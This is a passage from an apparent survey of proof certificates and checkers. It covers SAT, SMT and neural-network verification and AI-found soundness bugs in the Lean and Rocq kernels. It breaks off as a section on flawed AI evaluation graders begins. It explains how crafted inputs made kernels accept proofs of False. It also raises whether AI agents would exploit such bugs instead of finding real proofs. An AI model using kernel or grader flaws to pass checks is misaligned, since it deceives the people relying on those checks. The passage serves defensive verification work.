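- Step 6 adds the empty clause, which offers no alternatives and so can never be true. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then forces y to be true, and clause 4 is false.

Solvers mostly write such proofs in DRAT or LRAT format. Both replace variables with numbers and use 0 to end a list. If x is 1 and y is 2, the DRAT file contains only the two new clauses, written as the lines "1 0" and "0". The LRAT file has the lines "5 1 0 1 2 0" and "6 0 5 3 4 0". The first LRAT line means that clause 5 is "x" and that clauses 1 and 2 justify it, in that order.

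A DRAT checker has to search for the clauses that lead to the contradiction. An LRAT proof lists them, so its checker can be small enough for somebody to prove it correct. People often combine the formats. The solver writes a DRAT proof, an unverified program such as drat-trim finds the clauses and adds references to them, and a verified checker checks the result. If the unverified program makes a mistake, the worst that should happen is that the checker rejects a valid proof.

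Both formats also record when the solver deletes a clause it no longer needs, which reduces the checker's memory use. Both allow some steps that don't follow logically from the formula. For example, a solver may introduce a new variable z as shorthand for "x and y". Adding the clauses that define z can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, so a later contradiction still proves that the original formula is unsatisfiable.

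The best-known verified checker is cake_lpr, which Tan, Heule and Myreen published in 2021. They proved that if it accepts a proof, the formula has no solution. They wrote it in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler is also proved correct, so the guarantee extends to the machine code that runs. Users therefore don't need to trust the solver, however many bugs it has. They still have to trust the hardware, the operating system, the kernel that checked the proofs about cake_lpr and its compiler, and the formula itself.

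These proofs can be very large. Philipp collected 206 LRAT proofs that take up 21 gigabytes, and the largest is 4.6 gigabytes. A verified program can still check them quickly. Philipp had AI agents write an LRAT checker in Rust and prove it correct with Verus, and on one processor thread it was as fast as lrat-trim, an unverified checker. On 29 proofs of up to 150 megabytes, it was about eight times faster than cake_lpr. In exchange, the user has to trust the Rust compiler.

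### SMT solvers: more kinds of steps to justify

An SMT solver contains a SAT solver, but its proofs need more than clauses. Take the formula "x > 0 and x < 0". The SAT solver treats these as two unrelated statements that could both be true. The SMT solver's arithmetic component supplies the clause "not x > 0, or not x < 0". The proof has to justify that clause, for instance by adding 0 < x and x < 0 to get the contradiction 0 < 0.

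The proof also has to justify any changes the solver made to the formula before the search began, such as rewriting terms. Many of the string bugs that fuzzers found in CVC4 were in rewrite rules, and a proof that started from the rewritten formula would have missed them.

Alethe is a shared format for such proofs. Each step lists a clause, the rule that produced it, and the earlier steps it depends on. Carcara, an open-source checker written in Rust, checks the steps using exact arithmetic. It can also expand coarse steps into detailed ones, but *Alethe* (2021), a short paper on the format, warns that filling in the detail can be as hard as solving an SMT problem. A checker therefore has to do more of the solver's work when the solver leaves out more detail.

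cvc5 can write Alethe, and it also has a set of proof rules of its own called CPC. *Lean-SMT* (2025) compares two programs that check CPC proofs, on about 21,600 proofs from standard benchmarks. Ethos, a checker written in C++, accepted 98% of them. Lean-SMT, which rebuilds each proof inside the proof assistant Lean, managed 71%, and for most problems it took no more than about ten times as long. The difference in coverage comes with a difference in trust. A user of Lean-SMT relies only on Lean's kernel, while a user of Ethos relies on Ethos and on the file that defines the CPC rules, and a false rule in that file would let false proofs through. Some cvc5 proofs also contain holes, which are steps without a justification. Both programs check everything except the holes, so a user has to make sure there are none.

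Z3, the solver behind Dafny, F* and Verus, has been harder to cover. In 2021 *Alethe* mentioned that Nikolaj Bjørner was working on having Z3 write proofs as it runs, but that it was unclear how to include preprocessing and quantifiers (statements about all values of a variable). Philipp's agents have now modified Z3 to write certificates that include both, and built verified checkers for them. They certified Z3's answers to all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust programs that Verus had verified. This took 22 minutes, compared with the 23 minutes Verus had needed to verify the programs.

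This is a good result, but the test favored the format, because the programs were Philipp's own and the agents designed the format around the formulas that Verus produces from them. The format covers integers, real numbers, data structures and quantifiers, but not strings or the theory of arrays. A separate route handles bit-level and floating-point arithmetic. Philipp also found that Z3 in its default configuration gives a wrong "unsat" for a formula about finite sets. The formula states that a set B contains 0, that all its elements are among 0, 1, 2 and 3, and that the union of B with itself has four elements. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies it. The bug doesn't affect the 20 programs, because Verus never produces formulas about finite sets. The new checkers don't accept such formulas, so anyone who uses that part of Z3 has no certificate to catch the bug. Verus as installed today still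 accepts an "unsat" from Z3 without a certificate.

### Farkas' lemma: a contradiction you can add up

The solver cvc5 is far too slow for neural network verifiers to hand it their problems and use its proofs. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) gave it problems about the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 neurons each, and it solved none within two hours. Proofs about networks therefore come from specialised verifiers, and most of these proofs rely on Farkas' lemma, a fact about linear inequalities.

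The lemma applies to a set of inequalities, each requiring a weighted sum of variables to be at most some number. The inequalities have no common solution exactly when you can multiply each one by a number that is zero or positive, add the results, and get a false statement, such as 0 ≤ −0.5. These multipliers are the certificate that no common solution exists.

The small network from the first section had the output y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(1 − x), with x between 0 and 1. Write a for the first ReLU term and b for the second. A counterexample to the claim that y stays below 1.5 would have to satisfy three inequalities:

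a ≤ 1

−b ≤ 0

−a + b ≤ −1.5

The third inequality is y ≥ 1.5 with its signs reversed. Multiplying each inequality by 1 and adding them cancels everything on the left and leaves 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 on the right. The result, 0 ≤ −0.5, is false, so y can't reach 1.5. The whole certificate for this step is the list of multipliers, (1, 1, 1).

For the false claim that y never exceeds 0.5, the third line would end in −0.5, and the sum would be 0 ≤ 0.5, which is true and so not a contradiction. No other multipliers would give a contradiction either, because a = 1 and b = 0 satisfy all three inequalities.

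Farkas' lemma can also prove things that interval arithmetic can't. One of the robust-by-design networks used p = ReLU(0.1 + x) and q = ReLU(0.1 − x), which are never both 0. A ReLU's output is never smaller than its input, so 0.1 + x ≤ p and 0.1 − x ≤ q. A counterexample would also need p ≤ 0 and q ≤ 0. Adding all four inequalities cancels x, p and q and leaves 0.2 ≤ 0, which is false, so no counterexample exists.

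ReLU isn't linear, so a proof also needs rules for single neurons, such as "if x ≤ 1, then ReLU(x) ≤ 1", which gave a ≤ 1 earlier, and a way to split the problem into cases. For example, when x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never exceeds 1, but bounding each term separately only gives 2, because each can reach 1. Splitting by the sign of x gives the tighter bound, because one term is then always 0 and the sum is x when x ≥ 0 and −x when x ≤ 0. Each case has its own short proof, and the checker must confirm that the two cases cover every possible x.

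*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added proofs of this kind to Marabou. Marabou builds a tree that splits on one neuron at every branching point and has a list of multipliers at every end point. Each list is quick to check. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions involved. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), which proposes a format that any verifier could write, proves that with d variables, d + 1 inequalities are always enough. (The example above had two variables and used three inequalities.) The problem is the number of lists, because *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits can grow exponentially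 with the number of neurons.

### What the proofs cost

For the ACAS Xu networks, an average Marabou proof contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers. Of 180 problems, 57 failed because the proof filled 16 gigabytes of memory.

Most of that was unnecessary, because Marabou stores every bound it derives, whether or not the final contradiction depends on it. Isac and colleagues start from each contradiction, work backwards through the bounds it relies on, and delete the rest. They also delete bounds that only make a contradiction stronger than it needs to be. If the inequalities add up to 0 ≤ −2, for example, a bound that contributes only 1 of those 2 can be deleted, because 0 ≤ −1 is still false. On ACAS Xu, this cut the average proof to about 53,000 lists and the average checking time from 66 seconds to 8. The simplest version, which only removes unused bounds, eliminated all 57 memory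 failures, although 29 problems then ran out of time.

The largest network in these experiments classifies handwritten digits and has seven layers of 250 neurons. Before the pruning, Marabou took 21 minutes on average to find a proof for this network, and checking the proof took 27 minutes. Pruning reduced the checking time to 6 minutes and added about 2 minutes to the search.

PICID, a newer verifier from the same group, combines Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL. CaDiCaL handles the case splits and records them in LRAT, Marabou handles the inequalities, and PICID merges the two into one Alethe proof, which Carcara can check. These are the results when PICID ran on 16 processor cores and Carcara on one:

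| Networks | Neurons | "No counterexample" answers | With a complete, accepted proof | Average time to verify | Average time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision (ACAS Xu) | 300 | 110 | 98 | 618 s | 1,014 s |
| Control systems (CERSYVE) | 64–198 | 10 | 6 | 158 s | 71 s |
| Text classifiers (SAFENLP) | 128 | 263 | 216 | 124 s | 244 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST_FC) | 512–1,024 | 215 | 207 | 520 s | 263 s |

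*PICID* reports a success rate of more than 99%, which is correct for the proofs that Carcara finished checking. A user would care more about the share of all "no counterexample" answers that had a complete proof, which was 527 of 598, or 88%. Most of the others had no proof because Marabou reached the answer in preprocessing, which the proofs don't cover.

Three failures are the best argument for the method, because without certificates they would have looked like ordinary "verified" results. On the control systems, Carcara rejected two of PICID's proofs outright. In another case, PICID reported that there was no counterexample, but Marabou found one. PICID's proof had holes, which marked the parts of the search where the error could be.

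On problems without a counterexample, Marabou was 18% to 60% slower when it wrote proofs in Alethe than when it wrote them in its own format. That slowdown seems modest. A proof-producing verifier loses more by having to do without some methods, and a comparison with NeuralSAT gives an idea of how much. NeuralSAT proved 135 of the 180 ACAS Xu properties, against PICID's 110, and took 76 seconds on average. It can also write proofs, in a format that Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer designed in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. But these proofs leave much of the work to the checker, which took 47 minutes on average, and only 58 of the 135 answers had a proof that passed.

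### Checkers for network proofs

The checker itself is a weak point for all of these tools. Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the checker's C++ code uses floating-point arithmetic, as the verifier does. NeuralSAT's checker repeatedly calls an optimisation program that also rounds. Carcara avoids rounding and is independent of both verifiers, but nobody has proved it correct.

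Desmartin, Isac and colleagues tackled this problem for Marabou in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024). They rewrote its checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Their first design, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), already computed with unlimited precision, but they had proved only that it respected certain theorems of linear algebra. The version they published in 2025 has a full proof of correctness.

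Isac, Refaeli and colleagues know of no other formally verified checker for proofs about neural networks in general. However, the checker doesn't support basic shortcuts that verifiers use, including the rules for deriving tighter bounds on single neurons. Marabou has to produce its proofs without them, which restricts the checker to small networks. The Rocq-NN-Roll prover needs no certificates because its developers proved the verifier itself correct in the proof assistant Rocq, but so far it can handle only a few neurons.

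As of 2026, larger networks get weaker guarantees. A fully verified checker works for small networks. An unverified but independent checker with exact arithmetic has accepted proofs for networks of up to 1,024 neurons, and Marabou's own checker has done so for 1,750. Above that, users mostly rely on the verifier's answer without a checked proof.

### Why the fastest verifiers seldom write proofs

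α,β-CROWN, the winner of the last two competitions, replaces each curved or bent activation function with straight lines that lie above and below it. It combines these lines into a bound on the network's output, and if the bound is too loose, it splits the input region and tries again. A graphics processor does this for many regions at once, tens of thousands of them according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

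A proof would have to establish that each line stays on its side of the function, for every neuron in every region. For a network of 100,000 neurons and 10,000 regions, that could mean checking lines for a billion neuron-region pairs. Neurons that are always on or always off need no lines, and many of the other lines would be the same from one region to the next, but the record would still be huge. Lines differ between regions because α,β-CROWN adjusts them by gradient ascent to get the best bound. Isac and colleagues call proofs for this kind of method "inherently more complex" than their own.

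Rounding is another obstacle. Graphics processors are fast because they compute with short floating-point numbers, and a bound that is off in the seventh digit can fail an exact check even if the property is true. PICID avoids this by recomputing its multipliers as exact fractions before writing them down. This is practical for a thousand neurons, but for a million it would lose much of the benefit of using a graphics processor.

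Developers also have little incentive to produce proofs. A "verified" answer earns 10 points at VNN-COMP with or without one, and writing proofs takes time that could go to the next problem. The SAT Competition shows that a rule requiring proofs can change this, but when its organisers introduced theirs, SAT solvers could already justify nearly every step with simple operations on clauses. A similar rule at VNN-COMP today would exclude most of the fastest entrants or push them back to slower methods. A separate track for answers with proofs would be more realistic, and its results would show how much producing proofs reduces the tools' performance.

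### A valid proof of the wrong problem

Even a perfect checker only establishes that the conclusion follows from the problem it was given. Philipp found an example in Sundance, a new SMT solver that writes proofs. The standard input language lets a user add assumptions temporarily and withdraw them later, but Sundance ignored the command to withdraw them. For an input in which only a withdrawn assumption caused a contradiction, it reported "unsat" and wrote a proof, which Philipp's verified checker accepted. The proof was correct only for a problem that still included the withdrawn assumption. Philipp's SMT checkers prevent this by reading the original input themselves and accepting only assumptions that are still in force there.

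Neural network proofs are more exposed to this kind of error, because more happens between the user's file and the problem in the proof. PICID translates the network into equations, simplifies them, and only then starts to record a proof. Carcara checks the proof against those equations, not the original network. Suppose a faulty translation of the small network turned ReLU(1 − x) into ReLU(x). Then y would be ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0, and there would be a valid proof that y never exceeds 0.5. *TorchLean* (2026) lists similar errors that could occur in real networks, such as using the wrong rule to pad the edges of an image or making a mistake when exporting the network to a file. It tries to prevent them by defining the network once, inside Lean, and using that definition both to run the network and to check proofs about it.

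A checker can also have bugs. Philipp found that three SAT proof checkers, including drat-trim, accept "proofs" that satisfiable formulas are unsatisfiable. Nearly all the proofs about neural networks also assume exact arithmetic, so they don't account for rounding at run time.

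## Rocq and Lean: bugs in proof checkers and the move to verified ones

Several of the guarantees described so far depend on the kernel of a proof assistant. Murray's theory of rounding errors relies on Rocq's kernel, for example, and anyone who rechecks cvc5's answers with Lean-SMT relies on Lean's. In 2026, people using AI models got both kernels to accept proofs of false statements. Lean's developers responded with checkers that have correctness proofs, and in November mathematicians used one to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

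### How a small kernel checks a large proof

In an ordinary programming language, a type describes what kind of value an expression has, so 3 + 4 has the type "number". In Lean, statements are types too, and a proof is an expression of the matching type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If f is such a function and a is a proof of A, then f(a) is a proof of B. If c proves something else, the types in f(c) don't match and the kernel rejects the expression. The kernel checks a whole proof by working out the type of each part, then comparing the type of the whole with the statement.

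The kernel checks only the finished proof, so the proof can come from anywhere. One source is metaprograms, which construct definitions and proofs while Lean builds a project. Because a metaprogram can pass its results directly to the kernel, the kernel has to reject anything malformed without help from the rest of Lean.

The kernel matters more now that hardly anyone reads the longest proofs. People took about 20 work-years to write the 500,000-line formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In 2026 Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

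The worst bug a kernel can have is one that lets it accept a proof of False, a statement that by definition has no proof. Anyone with such a proof can prove any theorem, because everything follows from a contradiction.

As a second safeguard, Lean can export a finished proof to a file for other programs to check. The main external checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. For proofs from untrusted sources, Lean's developers recommend comparator, which confirms that the exported proof establishes the intended statement and then checks it with a kernel.

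### Early finds in Rocq and Lean

In March 2026 Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, with tips from experts, to look for bugs in Rocq and Lean. The search produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, none in Lean's official kernel, and some in alternative Lean checkers. Leonardo de Moura, who created both Lean and Z3, then argued that an attacker would have to defeat several Lean kernels at once.

The official kernel's clean record lasted about four months. On July 22 Lean's developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel accepted certain definitions that contained a free variable, a placeholder that has no meaning outside the part of a proof that introduces it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) plays down the danger because the exploit needs a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in cruder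 ways. Comparator users were unaffected.

### The Collatz conjecture, "disproved"

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found an exception. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" written with AI assistance. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it.

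It took two unrelated bugs, which de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The bug in Lean's kernel concerned inductive types, which people define by listing the ways to build a value. For example, a tree can consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because the smaller trees are inside another type, the list. To handle nesting, the kernel builds an auxiliary type, here "list of trees", and checks that type.

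Now suppose the trees sit inside a type called Box instead. Box takes two parameters, the type of its contents and a value p, called a phantom because the definition of Box never uses it. When the kernel built the auxiliary type for a box of trees, it dropped p, so it never checked what the author had written for p, even if it was nonsense.

nanoda did check that spot. Its own bug involved projections, expressions that take one field out of a record. A projection states which type of record it is reading, and nanoda didn't verify that the value really had that type. The Collatz proof had a projection with the wrong type in the place where the phantom parameter belonged. Lean's kernel skipped it, and the old nanoda read it and accepted it. Each program had the check that the other lacked.

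Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's program had a fix a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, suggested another explanation: models able to find such bugs had only just become available.

On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. De Moura's team had a fix within an hour, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) carries the same date. Unlike the bug of July 22, this one also worked on exported proofs, so comparator alone was no protection. (A security advisory on August 2, Brossard's *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026), wrongly told readers that no stable release had the fix yet.)

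The bug entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-72844 on August 20. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) rates its severity at 6.8 out of 10 and says that a victim would have to build a malicious project or import a malicious library. The published exploit defeated the kernel's caching by padding two expressions until their hashes, the short fingerprints that the kernel uses to look things up, were identical. The entry treats this as a way to reach the flaw and identifies the missing type check as the cause. It also attributes the wrong projection to Lean's kernel, whereas de Moura places that bug in nanoda. Checking the phantom arguments was enough to fix Lean, which supports de Moura's account.

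Some people proposed restricting metaprograms, since the exploit needed one. De Moura thinks this is misguided, because an attacker could bypass the restriction by writing Lean's compiled files directly. He concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both programs up to date. The kernels must also really be independent. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was ported from the official code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had also shared errors from a common library.

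### What OpenAI's models found

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for more mistakes. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the first batch led to six fixes: three for soundness bugs, one for a possible soundness bug, and two for other errors. Only one of the bugs also worked on exported proofs, and nanoda caught all six.

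Selsam's second batch of findings was harder to dismiss. On August 24, de Moura wrote a second postmortem about the bug hunt, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three new ways to prove False.

The strangest of them began with a cache that stored only correct results. The kernel tests whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test is sound but incomplete, so it may confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal. After confirming the first two equalities, it would therefore accept the third, which it would have rejected if it had checked that one first. The third equality is true, but other parts of the kernel relied on the test giving the same result every time. A carefully ordered series of checks led the kernel to generate a rule for using a data type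 that did not match the rule's own type, which made it possible to prove False. Lean's developers replaced the groups with a plain list of past checks and their results.

Another bug concerned the difference between proofs and data. Lean treats all proofs of a given statement as equal. For example, one proof of "there is a number greater than 0" might use 1 as the example, and another might use 2. If the number could be extracted from a proof, 1 would equal 2, because the two proofs are equal. The kernel forbids such extraction, but it must first check whether an expression is a proof. For some unusual expressions, the check returned "no" when it should have rejected the expression, so the ban didn't apply. nanoda had the same bug.

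The third route was a bug in memory management. Lean's runtime, the code that supports every running Lean program, counts how many places refer to each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could create enough references to overflow it. The runtime would then free an object that the kernel was still using. OpenAI's model turned this bug into a proof of False as well.

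| Bug in Lean's official checker | Release with the fix | Did nanoda stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameter (Collatz) | 4.32.2 | Old version no, current version yes |
| Four soundness bugs from Selsam's first batch, including the possible one | 4.33.0 | Yes |
| Equality cache | 4.34.0 | Yes |
| Test for proofs | 4.34.0 | No |
| Reference counter | 4.34.0 | Yes, since it doesn't use Lean's runtime |

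All of these exploits need deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician who writes an honest proof is very unlikely to trigger one. They matter when the proof comes from a person or AI system that might cheat. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that some people began to wonder whether AI agents would exploit a kernel bug instead of finding a real proof, but has not seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to.

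### Have independent checkers ever caught anything?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks exported proofs waste memory. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), written two days after the Collatz bug came to light, he said he knew of no case where an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. He compared independent checking to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first one breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either.

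Isabelle follows an older design, which Robin Milner devised about half a century ago. Only one section of the program, the kernel, can create theorems, and the programming language enforces this. Other code has to call the kernel to apply a rule of logic. The kernel checks each step as it happens, so the system doesn't need to store the proof.

The record since July 30 mostly goes against Paulson's claim about checkers. Of the eight actual or possible soundness bugs in the table, nanoda stopped six, and its current version stops the Collatz proof too. However, people already knew these proofs were false, because they or their AI models had built them as exploits. Nobody has reported a case in which a checker exposed a false proof that people had believed, so Paulson may still be right in that narrower sense. But a checker can still be worth having if it resists deliberate exploits, and nanoda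 did fairly well by that standard.

Paulson's second argument has held up better. Lean's kernel has rules for inductive types and recursion built in, which makes it large. Set theory and Isabelle's logic start from much less, and people derive inductive types and recursion from the basic rules outside the kernel, where a mistake can't cause a contradiction. Paulson, quoting Bertrand Russell, calls this "honest toil". The Collatz bug and at least one bug from Selsam's first batch were in the code for nested types. Paulson adds that several of Rocq's soundness bugs also came from advanced kernel features, specifically pattern matching with recursive functions. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone who cares most about soundness.

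The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for Lean checkers, provides more evidence that nested types are hard to get right. By late November it had 36 entrants, written in languages from Rust to COBOL, and tested each on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97. Nine entrants accepted at least one, and more than half of their errors involved nested types. Some entrants are variants of each other, so users can't count on 36 independent checks. The invalid proofs also include exploits of known bugs, which developers can fix in advance, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a checker has no undiscovered bugs.

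Lean's developers partly agree with Paulson on this point. Arthur Adjedj is working on a plan to simplify the kernel's logic and on simpler kernels. Breitner has written a tool, lean-inductive-models, that rebuilds every inductive type in a proof from five very basic ones and proves, rather than assumes, that the usual rules hold for the rebuilt types. Like nanoda, it caught the exploits of the equality cache.

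### A checker with a proof of its own

Adding checkers makes it less likely that all of them share a mistake, but a proof that a checker is sound would rule out whole classes of mistakes. Carneiro had been working towards such a proof for years with lean4lean. In August 2026 its consistency proof still didn't cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura expects that finishing the proof would have exposed the bug.

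Breitner didn't want to wait, so at the end of July he asked Claude to build a checker that would justify every step it took. Whenever it simplified an expression, it would also prove in set theory that the old and new expressions meant the same thing. After a few weeks the checker could handle a good part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but the extra proofs made it too slow for practical use. Breitner abandoned it, although lean-inductive-models came out of that work.

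The checker that succeeded is con-leche. Its proof covers every run of the program, so con-leche doesn't have to justify each step as it runs. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof interprets every Lean type as a set and every expression as a member of a set. The set for a true statement has a member, and the set for False is empty. The proof shows that every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has such an interpretation. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, that proof would be a member of the empty set, which is impossible.

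This rules out programming mistakes like those in the table, except the one in memory management. The proof covers the logic that con-leche implements as well as the code, so it also answers the worry that Lean's logic might be contradictory. Surprisingly, con-leche needs about 31% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel to check Mathlib, and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

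The theorem assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Werner that translates a closely related type theory into standard set theory plus a series of "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sets so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean can't prove its own consistency, so a proof about a checker for essentially all of Lean has to assume something that Lean can't prove. Most mathematicians would accept that this set theory is consistent far more readily than that thousands of lines of C++ contain no mistakes.

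The theorem also doesn't guarantee that con-leche accepts every valid proof. In the Kernel Arena, it declined (the equivalent of answering "unknown") on three of the 97 invalid proofs and six of the 150 valid ones because they used features it doesn't support.

The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so it would be circular to cite con-leche as evidence that the official kernel is sound. The proof is still evidence about con-leche itself, although a bug in the official kernel could have let a false proof through.

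The gap is small because the known bugs need deliberate exploits, and the proof is public, so people can search it for an exploit. Other programs can also recheck the proof. The Kernel Arena includes an export of con-leche in its test files, and many checkers, including nanoda, accept it. The main benefit is that users now have to trust the older kernels for only one proof, which experts can examine at leisure, rather than for every proof that a stranger or an AI sends them.

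### Bugs below the proof

Even a correct checking algorithm can give a wrong answer if the software that runs it fails. con-leche is a Lean program, so it depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, which its proof does not cover.

An experiment with lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean, shows the difference. Ten AI agents had built the library and proved, among other things, that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte always gives back the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude searched for bugs in a copy with the proofs and documentation removed, so that it wouldn't know the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105 million runs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, which it described as among the most memory-safe it had analysed.

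It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file could list the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime and affected every version of Lean up to then. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. On a 64-bit computer, this sum wraps around to 0 when it reaches 2^64, so if n was 2^64 − 1, the runtime reserved only 23 bytes. It then allowed the program to write far more data than that, which can overwrite other data in memory.

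The lean-zip bug didn't produce a false theorem, but a bug in the reference counter did a few months later. Lean also relies on an outside library, GMP, to calculate with very large numbers. Since September it has required GMP 6.3.0 or newer, because bugs in older versions could make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases.

Breitner's answer to this is con-ron, an AI-written translation of con-leche into Rust. He used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm. A compiler or runtime bug could make both programs accept an invalid proof only if it led to the same wrong answer in Lean and in Rust, which is very unlikely. Con-ron also adds to the trusted base, because its users have to trust Aeneas's model of what Rust code does.

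Lean has included these programs since version 4.35.0, released in October. The command `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel in a sandbox, which limits what a malicious project can do to the rest of the computer. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron, and a version of the official kernel designed to stop when memory is corrupted.

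### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read in a reasonable time, so mathematicians had to rely on software to check it.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the checks with Claude Code and posted the results as they came in. The exported proof took up 61.6 gigabytes, an extreme case of the burden that Paulson complained about. These were the results by late evening, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

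| Checker | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, on each of 175,187 compiled modules | Accepted | under two hours |
| Official kernel, on the exported proof | Still running | – |
| nanoda | Accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Accepted | 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, on each compiled module | Accepted, five modules only with a higher step limit | – |
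| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined | – |

The older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined because the proof used one inductive type that they didn't support.

The external checks mattered because Alpöge's proof used Lean 4.33.1, which has a string-handling bug in its runtime. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) showed that this bug could make Lean appear to accept a tiny, meaningless proof of a famous theorem. A similar trick hidden in 17 million lines would have been hard to spot, but it would also have had to work on nanoda, which doesn't use Lean's runtime.

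On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. By then the official kernel, con-ron, and several independent checkers in other languages had also accepted the export. Since a kernel doesn't check whether a theorem means what people think it means, the communities also used two programs to confirm that Alpöge had proved the exact Mathlib statement that experts had vetted beforehand.

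Few AI-written proofs get this much attention. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which included some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-generated code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet run those tests systematically in many cases, including OpenAI's papers.

Proof size is also becoming a problem. Sutherland estimates that running the full set of checks on the Riemann proof takes about 100 gigabytes of memory. One project already has more than 50 million lines of Lean, and some have proposed libraries of more than a billion. De Moura says current external checkers can't handle projects of that size because they read the whole proof every time. His team is working on a more compact file format and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

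## AI evaluation tools: benchmarks and graders that accept wrong answers

Mathematicians could trust the Riemann proof because experts had vetted the statement and several independent programs had checked the proof. AI evaluation tools offer nothing comparable. The software that computes a score can be faulty in ways that can't be detected from the score alone.

An AI evaluation tool has four parts. The task describes what the model should do. The environment holds the files, programs and network connections that the model can use. Scoring code marks each attempt as a success or failure, and reporting code combines the results into a figure such as "62% solved".

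Even when scoring code has no bugs, its design choices can affect the result. The LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source tool from the research group EleutherAI, runs language models on many standard question sets. For multiple-choice questions, it usually calculates the probability the model assigns to each option and treats the most probable one as the model's answer. Long options tend to lose under this rule because every extra word lowers the probability, so the harness can also divide each option's log-probability by its length. Log-probabilities closer to zero mean more probable. For example, if "Oslo" gets −4 and "the city of Bergen" gets −9, the first rule picks Oslo. Per character, the figures are −1 and −0.5, so the second rule picks Bergen. Whether the model is marked right or wrong can therefore depend on a setting that readers of the final score rarely see.

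The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect also runs agents, which take many steps and may execute commands in a sandbox. Their work is harder to grade than multiple-choice answers because the scoring code has to check a changed database or a rewritten program.

### An agent that does nothing and scores 38%

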